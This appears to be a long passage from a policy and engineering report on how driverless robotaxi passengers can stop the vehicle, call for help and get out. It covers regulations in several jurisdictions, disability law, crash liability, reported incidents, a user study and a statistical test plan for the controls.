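| United States (federal) | No general duty | No general duty | Ordinary door rules | A general ban on discrimination, with exact figures for longer buses |
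| California | Permit | Yes | The safety plan must cover it | The safety plan must cover disabled passengers |
| China | City permit | City permit, plus a national staffing ratio | Mechanical releases on new models from January 2027 | City permit |

The table omits the two UN rules of June 2026 because they do not yet bind any operator.

### The European right to ask for a stop

The clearest rule is the EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles that run in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Section 6 of Annex II requires the automated driving system to give people on board a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre that stops the vehicle. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock by themselves when it is safe, and passengers must have a way out of a stationary vehicle, through the doors or an emergency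 exit.

If the manufacturer's safety concept includes a "remote intervention operator", roughly the remote assistant of earlier sections, passengers must be able to call that person through an audiovisual interface marked with an unambiguous sign, such as the standard emergency-telephone symbol. The operator must have camera views of the cabin and the surroundings and be able to open a powered door. Motional's American arrangement, in which remote assistants get no picture from the cabin, would not meet the camera requirement. None of these duties apply if the safety concept needs no remote operator, so passengers in such a service may be able to stop the vehicle and get out but not to call anyone.

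Passengers have a right to request a safe stop, which may not be immediate. The vehicle must slow to a standstill "in the safest possible place", taking account of traffic and the road, and aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder after a severe failure of the automated driving system or the vehicle. A battery fire might count as such a failure, but an assault in the back seat does not. The regulation sets no deadline for stopping, so a car could comply even if it drove on for a minute at 100 km/h, covering 1.7 km, to reach the nearest safe lay-by. Mainline trains, by contrast, must start braking about ten seconds after an alarm if the driver ignores it.

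A manufacturer can therefore comply by offering only a pull-over request. If it also wants to allow an emergency stop in the lane, it must explain why the lane is the safest place to stop. The regulation's wording makes this awkward because it mentions danger from traffic but not danger in the cabin. The manufacturer should make the argument in its safety concept before approval, with smoke and violence as worked examples.

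Vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers have a lower limit of 2.4 m/s² for braking and cornering combined. This limit applies in normal driving unless specific traffic rules apply, and the force must build up gradually. The vehicle may exceed the limit in an emergency. A shuttle at 25 km/h needs about 10 m to stop at 2.4 m/s² and 6 m at 4 m/s², so if passengers only feel sick, it can stop more gently and travel only about 4 m farther.

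After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the vehicle may move again only when its own checks, or a person on board or at a remote desk, confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone. The vehicle can check that a sensor works again but not that an attacker has calmed down, so a stop that a passenger requested in an emergency needs a human check.

The remote operator may request that a stopped vehicle move to a better place at up to 6 km/h, but may not drive it. In Tesla's American fallback, remote staff drive the car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), which is outside that role.

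The regulation also prohibits the ADS from prioritizing the lives of people inside the vehicle over those of people outside it, so passengers may not choose the "egoist" setting of the ethical knob.

The manufacturer must write an operating manual with instructions for passengers on what to do when something fails. It must give the manual to the owner, the transport operator, remote staff and the authorities. It does not have to give it to passengers, so they may never see the instructions.

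Section 6 sets no height, force, sound or text for any passenger control. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied to services since June 2025, adds little. Its transport rules cover air, bus, rail and water services but not taxis, and they exempt self-service terminals built into a vehicle. A touchscreen that a blind passenger cannot use might therefore comply with both laws.

The 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, leaves section 6 unchanged. It mainly concerns automated valet parking, where a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. If the manufacturer allows people inside during parking, it must guard against foreseeable misuse. If it does not allow them, the system may operate only when no person or animal is in the car. Testers must also check what happens when someone inside uses the driving controls, but the car responds according to the manufacturer's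 declared strategy.

The amendment also prepares for mass-produced parking systems. Other driverless vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year across the EU. National governments can still regulate how these vehicles operate in local transport, so a city service may have duties to passengers beyond the EU minimum.

### The UN rules are not yet binding

UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 set common safety requirements for automated driving systems and a shared way of validating them. The UN's vehicle forum adopted both on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but the vote did not make either one law.

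The United Nations (2026) still called Regulation 185 a draft in a treaty notice of 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement object by 30 January 2027. It would then take effect at once, except in countries that objected or gave notice that they would not apply it yet.

The Global Technical Regulation falls under a different agreement, from 1998, which the United States has joined. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member should start bringing all or part of the regulation into national law, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot. An American operator will therefore have no new duty to passengers until NHTSA writes one.

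Both rules cover how an ADS and its users interact. They also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety cases, management systems and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

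That approach can accommodate unusual cabins, which a detailed rule about buttons might not, but it also lets two authorities judge the same stop control differently. A manufacturer should describe its passenger controls explicitly in the safety case, including the longest wait for a stop and which passengers cannot work each control. It should check the controls against both parts of the adopted text, the main proposal and a separate document of late changes (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

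### US federal rules and exemptions

Federal vehicle standards include no general requirement to give passengers a stop button or a way to make an emergency call. The current brake standard does require a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*.

In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping both requirements for vehicles without manual controls. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that on-board systems would have to apply the brakes, and a manufacturer could not rely on a command from outside the vehicle. Stopping distances would stay the same. The on-board requirement would usefully guard against a lost connection, but none of the changes Sidley describes would give passengers a control to replace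 the pedal. Robotaxi passengers lose little in practice, because operators already forbid them to touch the pedals, but NHTSA would still miss an easy chance to add a stop control for passengers.

Until the standards change, a manufacturer can apply for an exemption. NHTSA gave Zoox one for parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors, windscreen wipers and crash protection, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Zoox had to show that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. It had asked to build up to 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period (Federal Register, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements*, 2026). *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) gives the limit as 2,500 over the two years, but Smart Cities Dive confirms that it is annual, for a total of 5,000 vehicles.

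NHTSA can impose duties to passengers without a new standard by attaching terms to an exemption. NHTSA (2026) announced that it supervises Zoox through "operational authorizations", which it may change as the technology develops. Terms in the grant bind the vehicles for their whole lives, even after the permission to build them expires, according to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*. The authorizations go into a public docket, and anyone with an interest may petition NHTSA to modify an exemption. A disability organisation could therefore ask for an accessible stop in every Zoox without waiting for Congress.

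A requirement for audio contact with remote staff has to be explicit. In an earlier letter allowing demonstration rides, NHTSA noted Zoox's statement that such contact was possible at any time, but it did so when describing Zoox's request, before listing the conditions. A description of a company's plans is weaker than an order to carry them out, especially if the company later cuts staff.

A general federal duty may still come. On 10 March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems, which it expects to become one or more safety standards, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). A federal standard needs an objective test, so it could require that the vehicle begin to slow within one second of a press, which is easy to measure, but not that passengers feel in control.

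### California

Federal permission alone does not let a company carry paying passengers. Zoox also needed state and local approval, and in California two agencies share responsibility for granting it.

The Department of Motor Vehicles regulates driverless vehicles. Its 2018 rules required a communication link that let passengers and remote staff talk if a failure endangered anyone or kept the vehicle from working properly. This is close to an emergency call, but passengers also need help in emergencies that are not vehicle failures, such as a heart attack. The department revised its rules in 2026, and companies should check their passenger link against the new text.

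The Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service. Its 2020 decision on driverless service required companies to file a passenger safety plan. The plan has to explain how passengers can contact the company during a ride and get a timely, direct response from an employee. It also has to cover safe entry and exit, hostile people inside or outside the vehicle, and how these measures will work for passengers with limited mobility, impaired vision or other disabilities. Waymo updated its plan in January 2026.

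This rule ties accessibility to passengers' safety more directly than any other in the table. Its weakness is that the company describes its own arrangements and the commission judges whether the description is good enough. The commission accepted Waymo's plan even though it included neither a physical stop button nor a procedure for opening the car's doors without power.

### The United Kingdom, Germany and China

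The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates permits of up to five years for automated passenger services. A permit replaces taxi, private hire or bus licensing for the service it covers. Before granting one, the national authority must consult the emergency services and traffic authorities likely to be affected. If the service resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority must also consent.

The authority granting a permit can require, as a condition, a way for passengers to stop the vehicle, call for help or get out, although the Act does not list these. The Department for Transport's 2025 user requirements, which advise on textured stop buttons and doors that unlock in a fire, would be a good starting point for such conditions. They are guidance, so they legally bind an operator only if its permit repeats them.

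Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a "technical supervisor" for each driverless vehicle, a person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres remotely. When the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the people on board immediately. This helps passengers who are unconscious or cannot find the call button that EU rules require. While the vehicle is still moving, the passenger has to start the call. Vehicles with EU approval must also meet the EU's requirements for stopping and exiting. A vehicle approved only under Germany's national ordinance of 2022 needs a separate check against that ordinance's technical annex.

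In China, cities grant permits for robotaxi services, and Beijing, Shenzhen and Wuhan have their own regulations. The transport ministry's trial guidelines of December 2023 let fully automated taxis use remote safety staff if the city agrees, with at least one person for every three vehicles. Waymo has far fewer, with about one remote assistant for every 43 vehicles, although its assistants do a different job. A staffing ratio doesn't guarantee that someone will answer when passengers call, as those stranded in Apollo Go taxis in Wuhan found.

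China is ahead of the others on doors. A national standard taking effect on 1 January 2027 requires new car models to have mechanical door releases inside and outside. China is also preparing more detailed rules on driving systems. A Chinese representative told UN negotiators in January 2026 that the regulation would build on the global text and add further provisions.

### Disability law

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bans disability discrimination by private companies whose main business is carrying people. These companies must make reasonable changes to their policies and provide aids that let disabled people communicate. A company that offers deaf passengers only a voice call would have trouble defending that choice. How far these duties apply to the design of buttons and screens is open to argument.

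The federal rules on taxis are weaker for wheelchair users. A taxi company does not have to buy accessible cars, but any new van it buys must be accessible unless the company already gives disabled passengers an equivalent service. The distinction between cars and vans could matter for Waymo's van-like Ojai. NHTSA classes the boxy Zoox as a passenger car for its safety standards, but that does not decide how disability law should treat it.

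A bus longer than 22 feet (6.7 m) whose passengers choose where to get off must have a stop-request control next to the wheelchair space, between 38 and 122 cm above the floor. A passenger must be able to work it with one hand, without gripping tightly or twisting the wrist, using no more than 22.2 N of force, and the bus must confirm the request by sound and light. These numbers nearly match the working figures used earlier for wheelchair users' buttons. The rule covers a control for requesting the next stop from a driver, not an emergency control, and most robotaxis are too short for it to apply. Designers should still use the figures, because they come from a tested legal standard and cost little to meet.

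In the UK, when deciding whether to grant a permit, the authority must consider whether it is likely to improve understanding of how to design these services for older and disabled passengers. Permit holders must publish reports on the steps they take to meet those passengers' needs. An operator that has done very little could meet this reporting duty by saying so. This matters more when there is no driver, because the Equality Act 2010 places its duties to carry and help wheelchair users on taxi drivers personally.

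German law sets a guideline that 5% of vehicles in taxi and shared-ride fleets of 20 or more should be accessible. This improves a wheelchair user's chance of getting a ride, but it doesn't help a blind passenger find the stop button.

### Does a passenger need a driving licence?

Texas treats an engaged automated driving system as licensed to drive and requires no licensed human. Florida also does not require a licensed human to operate a fully autonomous vehicle. Requiring passengers to hold a licence would exclude many of the people who gain most from driverless vehicles, including blind people and children. It also makes no sense, because a passenger has no duty to take over.

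California's 2018 rules define a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle, who may summon it or enter a destination. The definition does not mention asking for a stop. A lawyer might argue that pressing a stop button is a role in operating the car, but the argument is weak, because a passenger who asks a bus driver to stop is not operating the bus.

In the UK, a "user-in-charge" must be ready to take over and needs a licence. Passengers on a journey with no user-in-charge do not need a licence. Germany applies its licence requirement to the technical supervisor.

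Under the EU regulation, a car with both manual and driverless modes may switch between them only at a standstill. Nobody has to take over while the car is moving, so a blind owner could in principle travel alone in driverless mode. National licensing law would have to allow this, and the owner would still need someone to move the car if it broke down.

The AV START Act, a 2017 Senate bill, would have barred states from discriminating against disabled people when issuing licences for fully driverless vehicles. It never became law, so the states still decide this.

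### When a passenger's stop causes a crash

Suppose a passenger on a motorway smells burning and presses the emergency stop. The car stops in its lane, and the car behind hits it. The injured people might claim against the driver behind, the robotaxi operator, the manufacturer or the passenger.

If a car is hit from behind after a passenger presses the stop button, the driver behind is often at fault for following too closely. The operator and manufacturer are also exposed to liability because the automated driving system controlled how hard the car braked and where it stopped, while the passenger only prompted the stop. Many American states judge a person facing a sudden emergency by what a reasonable person would have done under the same pressure. That rule should protect a passenger who honestly mistook a restaurant's smoke for a fire, but it would not protect a teenager who pressed the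 button as a joke.

| What happened | Who is likely to pay | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger presses because of a real or reasonably suspected danger | The driver behind, the operator or both | Whether the ADS should have gone on to a refuge |
| A passenger presses as a prank | The operator or its insurer first, with a possible claim against the passenger | How well a design must resist foreseeable pranks |
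| A small child presses by accident | The operator or its insurer | Whether a parent should have prevented it |
| The vehicle ignores a justified press | The operator or manufacturer | Whether calling the control a "request" excuses the delay |
| A passenger sees a danger and does not press | The operator or manufacturer | Whether the passenger's own compensation should fall |

Britain has the simplest system for victims. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, which could include a reckless passenger. An injured passenger who helped cause the accident may receive less.

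The law was written for cases where the vehicle, not an individual, is in control, so a stop button raises the question of whether a passenger who uses it has taken control. A pull-over request and an emergency stop probably both leave the automated driving system in control of the vehicle's motion. A lever that worked the brakes directly would be harder to classify, and an insurer might use it to dispute a claim.

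In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable for injuries without proof of fault, with a limit of €10 million per accident when a driverless function is in use. The passenger is liable only if at fault. Children under ten are not responsible for accidental harm in a crash involving a motor vehicle, so a seven-year-old who accidentally presses the button should not face a claim. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a driverless vehicle must compensate the victims when the vehicle is at fault, and may then claim against the manufacturer for a defect.

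New EU rules on defective products apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and take account of how people can be expected to use a product. A manufacturer that knows passengers press stop buttons out of curiosity, as they did in the Berlin shuttle study, will find it hard to argue that such use was unforeseeable. The rules also allow a court, in difficult cases, to presume a technical defect that the victim cannot prove.

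American law is the least settled because it varies by state. California holds carriers of paying passengers to a standard of "utmost care", which favours a passenger whose stop request went unanswered but does not settle how a jury should divide blame between a passenger who pressed stop and the company that designed the vehicle's response. Waymo assures passengers that they take on no responsibility for harm its vehicles cause, but that assurance does not clearly cover a crash that began when a passenger pressed stop. Operators should promise in their terms never to seek money from a passenger who pressed stop in good faith.

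Any such dispute will depend on records. The EU regulation requires the ADS to log the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, the reason where appropriate, and the position and time. The passenger's press is not on the list of events, so if the ADS ignored it, the log might not show it. The logged time need only be accurate to one second. An operator should therefore record every press separately, to a tenth of a second, along with the speed, the lane and what the ADS did next.

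## Testing the controls and finding failures

A log of button presses shows what a car did after a passenger asked it to stop, but it omits passengers who never found the button. Operators therefore need tests with people as well as service records. They also need to know which step of a request failed, because a hidden button and an unanswered phone need different fixes.

### Five places where a request can fail

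| Where the chain breaks | Example | What the operator's records are likely to contain |
|---|---|---|
| No control exists | A passenger wants to pause the trip to buy water, but the service has no such function | Nothing |
| The passenger does not find the control | The stop button is inside a preferences menu | Nothing, or a series of taps on the wrong menus |
| The passenger finds it but cannot use it | A blind passenger knows that the button is on the touchscreen but cannot feel it | Nothing, or touches that miss the button |
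| The passenger uses it, but the vehicle delays or refuses | The car passes free spaces after a pull-over request | A press and a late stop |
| The vehicle stops, but no human answers | A car stands on a fast road while the support line drops each call | A stopped car and an abandoned call |

Only the last two failures leave a clear record. An operator that studies just those two will improve its software and staffing but leave the cabin unchanged.

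### Three rides that went wrong

Jeremy Clarkson, a British broadcaster, booked two Cybercab rides in Texas for his *Sunday Times* column. Potter reports in *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* that the first car stopped around the corner from the pick-up point and stayed there while its assistant said it was moving. A Tesla representative told Clarkson to cancel and order another. By his account, the second car ran red lights and braked hard for obstacles that were not there. It drove past his destination, announced that it was looking for a safe place to pull over, and passed several places he thought suitable.

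The second ride seems to show a vehicle delaying, but that depends on whether Clarkson asked it to stop. Potter does not mention him pressing Pull Over or the Stop button in the ceiling. If he pressed neither, the car was slow to choose an ordinary drop-off but did not ignore a request. Potter stresses that Clarkson had no steering wheel or pedals to grab, but the car did have a door lever that can stop it in its lane. If Clarkson did not know about the lever, the failure came at the second step of the chain, finding the control.

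Al Bayan's *تاكسي تسلا ذاتي القيادة يتمرد على إعلامي «توب غير» ويرفض التوقف* (2026) adds that the car ignored requests to open the doors. This would be a serious fault if the car was parked, but a sensible precaution if it was moving. Both articles describe the same passenger's experience, so they do not corroborate each other. The car's data could show whether the lights were red, whether anyone pressed a control, and why the ADS rejected each stopping place.

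The first car is easier to classify. Its assistant gave a false report, but the human link worked, since the representative answered and told Clarkson what to do.

*California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car*, from ABC7 Los Angeles (2026), describes a more dangerous ride. In May 2026 Elliot Slade and his fiancé were about five minutes into a journey on Highway 101 when their Waymo reached a construction zone. After trying to merge into other lanes, it "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", Slade said. A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". The Waymo eventually left the zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood.

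Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after some drove into construction zones, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents, based on the company and federal filings. Some of the cars had passed ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Seven of the incidents happened on Bay Area roads in a single day. Waymo restricted its cars' access to freeways while it worked on the problem. Popa (2026), in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, reports that this was the company's sixth recall and that a rider who had expected to die received three free rides.

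It is much less clear what the passengers could do. ABC7 Los Angeles does not report whether Slade tapped Pull over or called support. Waymo's safety plan describes no emergency stop, so at most he could have asked the car to look for a safe place to stop, using a system that had just failed to recognise a closed road. This suggests a failure at the first step, a missing control, but it does not show that a pull-over request would have failed. The number of incidents does not show how many of the cars had passengers, or how many of those passengers tried to stop the car.

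The third case reached the news in January 2025, when a Waymo in Arizona kept circling a car park with its rider on board. The rider filmed himself on the phone to support while this happened. His video is better evidence than a recollection, but it does not show what the ADS had detected or what the support agent's screen displayed. The chain broke at the fourth step because the car did not stop promptly after a human answered the call. A test of the support line should therefore measure the time taken to solve the caller's problem as well as the time taken to answer.

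### What the 2026 robotaxi study found

News reports rarely cover problems such as a hidden button, so researchers have to look for them. Deng and He interviewed 18 people in October and November 2025, all of whom had taken a robotaxi within the previous six months. They asked for screenshots or trip records as evidence, and the interviews averaged nearly an hour. The researchers also took 22 rides themselves between October 2025 and January 2026, 12 by Deng alone and 10 by both, and recorded what happened in diaries, voice notes and photographs.

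After the ride on which Deng panicked because the car was crawling, the two researchers began inspecting emergency controls. They noted the inconspicuous SOS button in Pony.ai's cars, and several other faults:

- The safety video did not play on every trip, and its lettering was small and "cute".
- The video told passengers to press an emergency button to release the door, while a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice.
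- The cars carried emergency hammers, but neither the video nor the safety card explained how to use them.
- Nobody explained to Deng afterwards why the car had slowed down.

The contradictory door instructions could cause a failure at the third step. A passenger may find the handle, pull it once, remember the video and start searching for a button.

The participant who could not find an SOS button was a 25-year-old woman who had taken two Apollo Go rides in Shanghai. The researchers noted the button in a different company's cars, so her account does not confirm theirs. Her car may have had a button that was hard to find, or none at all. An operator would need to label a hidden button or install a missing one.

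Other passengers described missing controls. One could not ask the robotaxi to go a little further, so he got out beside 200 metres of guardrail and had to walk along the road next to passing cars. Pony.ai lets passengers drag the pick-up point on their phones, but the researchers could not tell how far the car would move for a given distance on the screen.

The study is good evidence that these problems exist but weak evidence of how common they are. The participants were all between 19 and 29, and 16 of the 18 had used Apollo Go. The published table gives their age, sex and education but not whether any had a disability. The researchers' own 22 rides are too few to estimate a rate precisely, since one frightening event in 22 rides is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 23%.

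### A test plan

Test participants should be new to the cabin, as many passengers are. The pass marks in the table are proposals based on the emergency stop and emergency call described earlier. An operator with better data should replace these marks.

| Measure | Start the clock when | Stop the clock when | Proposed pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and working a control | The participant hears the prompt | The control registers the press | 5 seconds for the stop and the call |
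| Unintended activations | The passengers board | They leave | A rate low enough that an immediate stop is still worthwhile on that type of road |
| Time to standstill | The participant presses | The wheels stop | 5 seconds from 50 km/h for an emergency stop. For a pull-over, a limit that the operator publishes |
| Time to a human answer | The participant presses or sends a text | A person replies to what the participant said | 10 seconds for an emergency call |
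| Understanding | The vehicle has responded | The participant has said what will happen next | A correct account of what the car will do and whether it is safe to get out |

To test whether passengers can find a control, researchers should describe a situation without naming the control. They could say "You smell smoke. Do what you would normally do" instead of "Press the emergency stop," which tells participants that a stop exists and that they should use it. Other prompts could involve nausea, a companion who collapses, or a car that is driving through cones. Each participant's first attempt matters most, because afterwards they know where the buttons are, so researchers should vary which prompt comes first.

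Finding the stop button often takes longer than stopping the car. Suppose a passenger needs four seconds to find the button in a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car covers 56 m during the search, 7 m before it reacts and 24 m while braking. The search accounts for nearly two thirds of the 87 m total, and a company that tests only from the button press onwards doesn't measure it.

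Everyone should wear a seat belt during the test. The trials should cover each seat, a dark cabin, loud music, a phone with a dead battery and a screen that doesn't work. Blindfolded sighted people are poor substitutes for blind people because they lack practice in searching by touch and may have seen the cabin beforehand.

If a participant has not found the control after a minute, the researcher should record a failure. Leaving that person out of the average makes the result misleading. If eight people each take four seconds and two never find the button, the average for those who succeeded is four seconds. The control would pass, even though a fifth of the participants could not stop the car.

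**Unintended activations.** Sixty rides without an accidental press are too few to measure this rate, which could still be nearly one ride in twenty. It takes about 3,000 such rides to show that the rate is below one in a thousand. Before collecting that many, the designers can try to cause accidental presses by loading bulky luggage, letting children climb over the seats and asking cleaners to wipe every surface. Once the service opens, staff should sort presses into accidents, curiosity, misunderstanding and genuine alarm, because a raised rim around the button prevents accidental presses but doesn't stop people pressing it out of curiosity.

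The first trials of how long the car takes to stop should take place on a closed track, with a test engineer who has a separate way to stop it. Later trials should include heavy traffic, a road with no shoulder and a lost connection to the control centre. The test team should record when the car starts to slow, when it stops and when the door can open.

Averages are particularly misleading for pull-over times. If 19 requests take 30 seconds each and the twentieth takes ten minutes, the average is just under a minute. The operator should report the median and the slowest cases. It should also have people watch the recordings and mark every place where the car could legally and safely have stopped. The marks would show whether a long search was unavoidable because the kerb was full or whether the software passed up usable spaces. That would settle most of the argument about a ride like Clarkson's.

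Testers should measure how long it takes to reach a person, not a recorded greeting. They should call and text unannounced at the busiest hours, and some should pretend that they cannot speak freely. They should also place a hundred calls at once, since ordinary test calls would not have revealed the overload that occurred in San Francisco and Wuhan.

After the car responds, a researcher can check the passenger's understanding by asking, "What will it do now?", "Can you get out, and on which side?" and "Is anyone steering it?" Misunderstandings are easy to miss without such questions. One of Deng and He's participants believed that the cabin camera was only for calls and recorded nothing.

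European approval authorities can already run such tests, because the European Commission's 2022 regulation lets them test any of the technical requirements, including a passenger's means of requesting a stop. The valet-parking test in the Commission's 2026 amendment does not measure how long an untrained passenger takes to find a control.

### How many people to test

Suppose each person has the same chance *p* of failing to work a control. The chance that *n* people all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean result leaves room for any value of *p* that would produce it at least 5% of the time, so the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

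*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large samples this is close to 3/*n*. The last column of the table shows how likely a test is to reveal a problem that affects one person in ten.

| People tested, with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result | Chance that a problem affecting 10% of people would have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 27% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% |
| 20 | 14% | 88% |
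| 30 | 10% | 96% |
| 60 | 5% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |

If all 60 people in a test find the stop button, the true failure rate could still be almost 5%. If ten of those 60 are blind, the failure rate among blind passengers could be as high as 26%. The company can truthfully report that everyone found the button while knowing very little about the passengers most likely to fail.

Pooling can also hide failures that did occur. Suppose three of the ten blind participants cannot find the button and all 50 sighted participants can. The pooled success rate is 95%, which might meet the company's target. Among blind participants it is 70%, and their true failure rate could be as high as 61%. Every group therefore needs its own result and pass mark. To show a failure rate below 5%, a company needs to test 59 people in each group with no failures, or 93 if it allows one.

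Recruiting 59 deafblind passengers may be impossible in one city, but a trial should still include those it can recruit and report the uncertainty. Small samples are much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If 30% of wheelchair users can't operate a control, a test with ten of them has a 97% chance of revealing the problem. A sensible programme would test five to ten people from each group, fix the faults they find, repeat until new participants stop failing, and only then pay for a large trial.

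All 12 wheelchair users in the Michigan tests reported earlier docked successfully, but by the same arithmetic, the true failure rate among similar people could still be 22%.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Ten people who each press the button six times provide less evidence than 60 people who each press it once, because someone who cannot raise an arm will fail every time and someone who has learned where the button is will keep succeeding. Vehicles are not independent either, because cars running the same software can make the same mistake wherever they meet the same kind of roadworks, as the seven Waymo incidents in a single day suggest. Sixty successful stops on one street may provide little more evidence than a single stop there.

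The formula is also valid only if the participants resemble the passengers. Volunteers for a robotaxi trial are probably more confident with technology than the average rider, and they know something is about to happen. Both differences make the results look better than they will be in service.

User trials cannot establish whether a button is mechanically reliable. The European metro standard allows at most one failure per 100,000 hours, and showing at 95% confidence that a button meets this limit takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. Bench tests are therefore needed, along with an automatic check of every button before each trip.

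### What the car should record

The EU lists 17 occurrences that an ADS must record, and a passenger's request to stop is not one of them. If a request leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre, the manufacturer can enter the request as the reason for the manoeuvre, but a request that the ADS does not act on may leave no record.

| Event | On the EU list? | What the operator should add |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger presses stop | No | Which control, which seat, the speed and the lane |
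| The ADS starts a minimal risk manoeuvre | Yes | Which press caused it |
| The ADS keeps driving after a request | No | Every stopping place it rejected, with the reason |
| The vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition | Yes | The time since the press, and which side was safe for getting out |
| A passenger opens an emergency call | No | The time in the queue, the first human reply and how the call ended |
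| A remote operator sends an instruction | Yes | What the passenger had asked for |
| A passenger pulls a door handle | No | The speed, and whether the door opened |

The EU list includes requests that the ADS sends to a remote operator. An ADS request for help passing a parked van therefore leaves a record, but a passenger's request for help leaving the car may not. The 2026 amendment did not change the list.

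TRL, a British transport research organisation, compares this kind of recorder to an aircraft's black box and says the challenge is choosing data that explain collisions, near misses and emergency manoeuvres. An ignored request to stop may involve none of these. For example, a passenger having a stroke may ask to stop and get no response, while the car drives normally for another ten minutes.

The regulation recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, enough for six months at about 14 a day. A busy robotaxi that stored 20 a day would fill it in about four months, after which new entries could replace the oldest. Passengers' requests should go into a separate store so that routine events cannot overwrite them. The recorded data must survive a crash and remain readable without the vehicle's main power supply, and the operator's passenger log should meet the same standard.

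Staff also need to look for passengers who wanted to stop the car and could not. Some leave traces, such as repeated taps on the wrong menu, a door handle pulled at 40 km/h, or the word "stop" in a conversation that the voice assistant classified as small talk. Others leave no trace, but the operator can find some of them by asking a random sample of passengers after the ride, "Did you want the car to stop at any point?" The sample has to include passengers who pressed nothing as well as those who did, and blind and deaf passengers have to be able to answer the question. If a missed stop occurs on one ride in a thousand, answers from 3,000 rides have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

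A record that combines seat, time, voice and disability is sensitive. Most analysis needs only the type of control, the delay and the outcome. Investigators can open the rest of the record when a passenger complains or someone is hurt.

### What companies publish

Robotaxi companies have disclosed more about their staff than about their passengers' requests. Waymo's typical answering time does not show how long callers waited in the worst cases, and its count of long stops during the San Francisco power cut does not show how many passengers were on board. No operator appears to publish how often passengers ask to stop, how long the cars then take, or how many emergency calls go unanswered.

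An operator could publish the following every three months without exposing anyone's identity:

- pull-over requests, emergency stops and emergency calls per 10,000 rides, with streets and motorways separate;
- the median and the slowest 5% of times from request to standstill, and from call to human reply, with voice and text separate;
- the number of requests that the vehicle refused or the passenger repeated;
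- the results of the latest user tests for each disability group, including the number of people tested.

The number of button presses should always appear beside the test results, because a company can reduce that number by making the button harder to find.
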